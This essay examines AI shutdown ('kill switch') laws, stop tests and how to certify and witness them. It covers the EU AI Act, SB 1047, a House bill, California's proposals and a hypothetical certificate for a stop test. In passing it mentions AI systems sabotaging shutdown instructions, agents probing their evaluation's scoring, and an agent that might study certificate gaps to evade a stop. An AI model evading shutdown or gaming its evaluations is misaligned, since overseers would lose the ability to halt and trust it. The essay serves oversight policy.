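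A supplier's stop doesn't work on a model that customers run independently, and some buyers will choose open weights for that independence. In June, one government's order cut off Fable 5 users worldwide. A company running a Qwen model on its own servers could not have lost it that way.

Supporters of open release can argue that an off-switch is the wrong test, because publishing a model is more like publishing a book than running a service. Nobody expects a publisher to recall every copy of a chemistry textbook. The decision comes before publication and depends on what readers could do with the book that they couldn't do without it. Every open model, harmless or dangerous, fails a test of whether its developer can stop it, so the result doesn't help tell them apart. A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would effectively ban open release.

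The comparison with a book is weaker for a model that can act. Someone can connect model Y to tools its developer never considered, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that new prompting or tool-use methods can make a model more capable long after its release. The pre-release assessment therefore has to anticipate techniques that don't exist yet, and the developer can't correct a mistake afterward. The risk of such a mistake is probably modest for a small model that does nothing older models can't do. It is much larger for a model near the frontier, and the developer's inability to stop such a model is a reason to demand stronger evidence before release.

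Both sides can agree that it is pointless to test whether model Y's developer can stop it completely. They disagree about how well an assessment before release can predict what people will later do with the model, which is an empirical question that stop tests can't answer.

Stop tests still apply to anyone who runs a copy. If the travel agency runs model Y on two of its own servers, it can claim that within five minutes of a command neither server is running the model and its agent makes no further changes to bookings. It can test this by stopping both servers, checking their processors and reading the airline's records. The agency can get better evidence about model Y than about model X, because it owns the machines and doesn't have to trust a supplier's account. But even thousands of such claims from careful companies would cover only those companies' servers, and would leave out everyone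 who doesn't want to be tested.

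## Laws that require a working stop, and what counts as proof

A government could make companies run tests like these. So far, most laws and bills require a company to be able to stop an AI system but don't specify how it should prove that it can.

The table compares four texts. The EU's AI Act is law. SB 1047 was a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its main requirement was the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The last row covers recommendations that Newsom's administration published in November 2026, as summarized in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

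| Text | What must stop | How far the duty reaches | Test or evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A high-risk AI system, which must halt "in a safe state" | That one system | None in the clause |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model and its derivatives | Only what the developer controls | A yearly independent audit of compliance |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Inference (the computing of answers), user access, chosen accounts, and the "technology" as a whole | Companies that sell access to a system built with over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it | None before an emergency order; afterward, the company's confirmation and a government audit |
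| California recommendations | Models, in an emergency | Developers of large AI systems | A demonstration that the developer can shut them down |

Under the EU Act, whether a system is "high-risk" depends mostly on what people use it for. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, but an app that rebooks flights is not. A recruitment firm that builds a screening tool on model X would need a "stop" button for the tool, but that button need not affect model X anywhere else.

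Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez cites, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. That wording also seems to apply to a service rather than the model behind it.

SB 1047 would have applied to the model itself, but only to what the developer controls, which would have excluded every downloaded copy of model Y. It was unclear whether copies on a cloud partner's servers would have counted. The EU clause, SB 1047 and the House bill all lack a time limit in minutes or hours, so a stop that takes most of a day could satisfy any of them if a court accepted it as prompt.

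### What the House bill would and would not prove

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Act on July 23. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes it as a duty on developers, but the text covers any company that operates a large model, sells access to it and earns enough from it. A cloud provider that resells model X could therefore have its own duty to stop it. The hardware wholesaler would not, because it uses the model without selling access. A developer that only publishes weights probably would not be covered either, although the bill directs the government to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions each year.

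The bill lists "stop inference", "terminate user access" and "shut down" as separate abilities but doesn't define "shut down". If it means that no server can load the model, the refusals that ended access to Fable 5 in June would demonstrate the second ability but not the third. Agents are a harder case. The bill counts software that runs autonomously on AI as an AI system, so "shut down" might also cover an agent's harness, which often belongs to a customer that has no duty under the bill.

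The only mandatory check comes after an emergency order from the Secretary of Homeland Security. The company has to confirm that it has carried out the order, and the government then verifies this through an audit, an on-site inspection, forensic work or telemetry (data that systems report about themselves). This is a good rule for confirming a stop because it doesn't rely on the company's announcement, but it would reveal a broken stop only when someone needed to use it. Within 180 days, the government would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down models, which could describe a test.

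The Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as an AI system causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage, sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The June directive concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which is none of these, so this bill would not have supported it. The definition also excludes events during "structured testing", so a company would not have to report a failed stop drill.

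Another clause excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages testing, because a company can find and repair a broken stop without risking a fine of up to $2 million a day. But the 30 days start at discovery, so a company that never tests is no worse off under the clause. On its face, the clause could also excuse a company whose stop failed during an emergency order, when the fine would otherwise be up to $20 million a day. A better version would excuse only defects that the company found in its own tests and reported.

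### California's order and the position in December 2026

On September 18, Newsom signed an executive order that puts more emphasis on proof. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), he asks officials for recommendations on a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent verification organization continually checking that the switch works.

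California's executive order gave state agencies until November 16 to report on whether an AI "kill switch" was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). It did not require any company to build one. Governor Newsom said the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", as quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*, and appointed four experts to help define it. One of them, the former White House official Jason Goldman, called "whether a model can be reliably shut down" one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

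The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that companies develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models and that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters describes a demonstration that would take place before any emergency, which the House bill does not require. The value of that demonstration depends on what the developer has to demonstrate. Model X's old Wednesday drill, for example, is a kind of demonstration, but it covers only one region for ten minutes.

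The proposal would not leave that decision to the developer. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, reports that the state would set standards and licensed verification organizations would turn them into test procedures. These organizations would need enough access to the models to run the tests, and would give regulators their unredacted findings.

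The proposed emergency power could be used earlier than the one in the House bill. The state could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. An order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and draw lessons, and it could collect the kind of records that are still missing for June.

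None of this was law at the start of December. Saxena reported on November 26, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he leaves office. Legislators were due back on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has also promised to act quickly on shutdown authority.

The House bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches could win large majorities in both parties, but considers this less certain than support for measures such as protecting model weights from theft. Overriding a veto by President Trump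 would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

### Perez's survey of laws and incidents

Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart. The House bill would require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, but it sets no conditions for a restart.

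Perez also studied about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different companies separately classified each incident using rules fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, about 80 percent involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, the models recorded what was missing, which was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and agents. A technical stop test can help only when the technical means are missing.

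The 80 percent includes incidents in which nobody tried to stop anything, so it is not a failure rate for stops. It probably also leaves out many successful stops, since a system that staff switch off before it does damage rarely appears in a collection of harmful incidents. News reports may not mention that a company later turned a system off.

Using two language models as classifiers gives little protection against shared mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and may misread a vague news story in the same way. If both models misclassified the same 10 percent of incidents, no disagreement would reveal the errors, but at least 70 percent of the incidents would still have had no stop. The finding about what was missing is less secure, because it required the models to judge what somebody could have done. People could check both findings by classifying a random sample.

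One of Perez's examples shows that a legal duty to install a stop is not enough. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The law required the button and the sign, but inspecting them would not have revealed that nobody would press the button.

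Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at each place where someone could halt an agent, emergency authority over the infrastructure the agent runs on, and an enforceable right for authorities and independent evaluators to access evidence. That access would help a regulator decide when to order a stop, and the same evidence could show whether the stop worked.

### Two certificates for one test

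Suppose a law requires model X's developer to certify a stop test. The developer chooses to test the stop on version 3, an old version that handles 4 percent of the traffic, through its own interface and through clouds A, B and C.

At 2:00 am on Saturday, December 5, 2026, a coordinator phones the engineer on duty without notice and asks for the stop. At 2:09 the engineer sends the command and contacts the cloud providers. The developer's interface refuses new requests from 2:10, clouds A and C from 2:16, and cloud B from 2:40. The last overnight job, in cloud C, finishes at 3:52. Testers keep sending requests until 2:00 am on Sunday and get only refusals.

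The developer's press office might write this certificate:

> Model X passed its emergency shutdown test in December 2026. The test showed that the company can shut the model down worldwide, on every platform, within minutes. An independent auditor verified the result.

Each phrase has some basis in the test, but the whole is badly misleading:

- **"Model X"** was still answering 96 percent of its usual requests, because only version 3 stopped.
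- **"Can"** is a promise about next time, which a single pass hardly supports.
- **"On every platform"** suggests that customers' apps and agents stopped too, and nobody checked them.
- **"Within minutes"** fits new requests, but the overnight job ran for almost two hours after the call.
- **"Verified"** could mean that the auditor ran the test, or only that the auditor read the developer's account of it.

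An exact certificate for the same test is longer and less impressive.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Version 3 on the developer's interface and in all twelve regions of clouds A, B and C |
| End state | Refusal of every new request, with no jobs still running; other versions unaffected; weights kept |
| Date | 2:00 am on December 5 to 2:00 am on December 6, 2026 |
| Method | Phone call without notice; a request every ten seconds to each interface from a total of 40 outside accounts; an overnight job in every region; all four companies' logs of completed requests |
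| Conditions | Low traffic; a working control plane; clouds warned of the week but not the hour |
| Longest stopping time | From the call: 40 minutes for new requests (cloud B) and 1 hour 52 minutes for work in flight (cloud C) |
| Exclusions | Other versions; customers' saved answers; agents' credentials, tools and scheduled jobs; finished batches awaiting download; any stolen copy of the weights; detection of the problem and the decision to stop |
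| Events that void it | A change to the permissions system or the stop command; a new cloud partner, region or kind of request; a failed stop or drill; evidence that the testers' accounts could not have detected a failure; March 5, 2027, if nothing else has voided it |

The times run from the phone call, so they include the nine minutes the engineer needed to send the command.

The expiry date covers changes the developer doesn't hear about, such as cloud B reorganizing its emergency desk. New weights alone don't void the certificate, since the stop works through permissions and commands. But if a new version comes with different server software, the developer should rerun the test.

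The certificate describes a version no longer in use, but an overseer mainly wants to know about version 4, which handles most of the traffic. The developer can reasonably argue that version 4 uses the same command and cloud procedures, but should do so in a separate statement, so that readers can distinguish the argument from what the testers measured. The argument would also have to address the extra load on other models.

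### Who should witness the test

Using the developer as the witness to a stop test costs the least, and it is the only practical choice for automated tests that run every day. But the developer also gains the most from a pass, and even an honest one can announce a stop too early, as Anthropic did in June.

A paid auditor has a reputation to protect but also depends on the developer for work. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. California's advisers recommend licensing auditors and revoking the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Assignment would address the pressure more directly, because an auditor could report a failure without worrying that the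 company would hire someone else next year.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry and standards for AI auditors.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such evaluators in September, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement, as Perez notes. An embedded evaluator could watch the servers unload a model, which outsiders can't confirm by sending test requests, and could ask for a drill on a night when nobody expects one. But being called embedded doesn't guarantee that access. Zvi's November newsletter, *AI #195*, calls OpenAI's evaluators only "somewhat embedded". An evaluator at the developer also can't see cloud B's servers, and may become reluctant to embarrass colleagues after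 a year in the same office.

A government agency can demand evidence from companies that have no contract with the auditor. Under the House bill, the Secretary could subpoena cloud B's logs. But an agency may have few people who understand the systems, and under the bill its inspectors would go in only after an emergency order, when they have the least time to learn them.

No single party can observe the whole deployment, so an overseer should divide the work. The developer can run the daily tests and publish the results. A few times a year, an auditor assigned by the state should choose the night, make the phone call and send requests from accounts that the developer cannot recognize as test accounts. During the same drill, an embedded evaluator can watch the developer's servers, and the agency can collect the cloud providers' logs.

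The logs matter because test accounts are only a sample. If one customer in 50 kept access to version 3 by mistake, 40 accounts chosen at random would have a 55 percent chance of including such a customer, and the auditor would need 149 for a 95 percent chance. A complete log would show every request answered after the stop, including those from customers whose accounts the auditor could not use.

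### Does publishing the gaps help attackers?

An attacker can also use a certificate's list of exclusions to find where the stop doesn't reach. Someone who has taken over a customer's account might choose cloud B on a Saturday night, knowing that it takes half an hour longer to stop than the others. An AI agent with internet access could read the certificate too. OpenAI's agents spent part of July figuring out how their evaluation's scoring system worked, so a future agent might plausibly study its own stop procedure.

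The House bill would address this objection by exempting nonpublic information that companies submit to the Secretary from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws. Companies could then report their faults more frankly, but the exemption would cover passed tests as well as unrepaired faults, so the public might never learn whether a company had tested its stop.

Most of the exclusions on the certificate are of little use to an attacker. It is well known that customers save answers and that agents hold credentials, and anyone with an account can time a stop from outside, as Willison did in June. But customers need these exclusions. The travel agency can't know that it has to clear its own saved answers unless the developer says that the stop doesn't clear them.

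Other details are more dangerous to publish, such as the name of a region that failed to stop, the hours when nobody answers a cloud provider's emergency line, or a type of account that kept its access. Security researchers face the same problem when they find a software flaw. They often tell the maker privately, then publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it.

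A stop certificate could follow the same practice. The developer would immediately publish the boundary, the date, the longest stopping time and the general exclusions, and give the regulator the names and details in a confidential annex. In the public version, the developer might write "one cloud partner took 40 minutes" without naming cloud B. The developer would publish the part of the annex about each fault once the fault was repaired or the deadline passed. The regulator could extend the deadline if a repair depended on another company, but the public certificate should still show that a fault remains open and since when.
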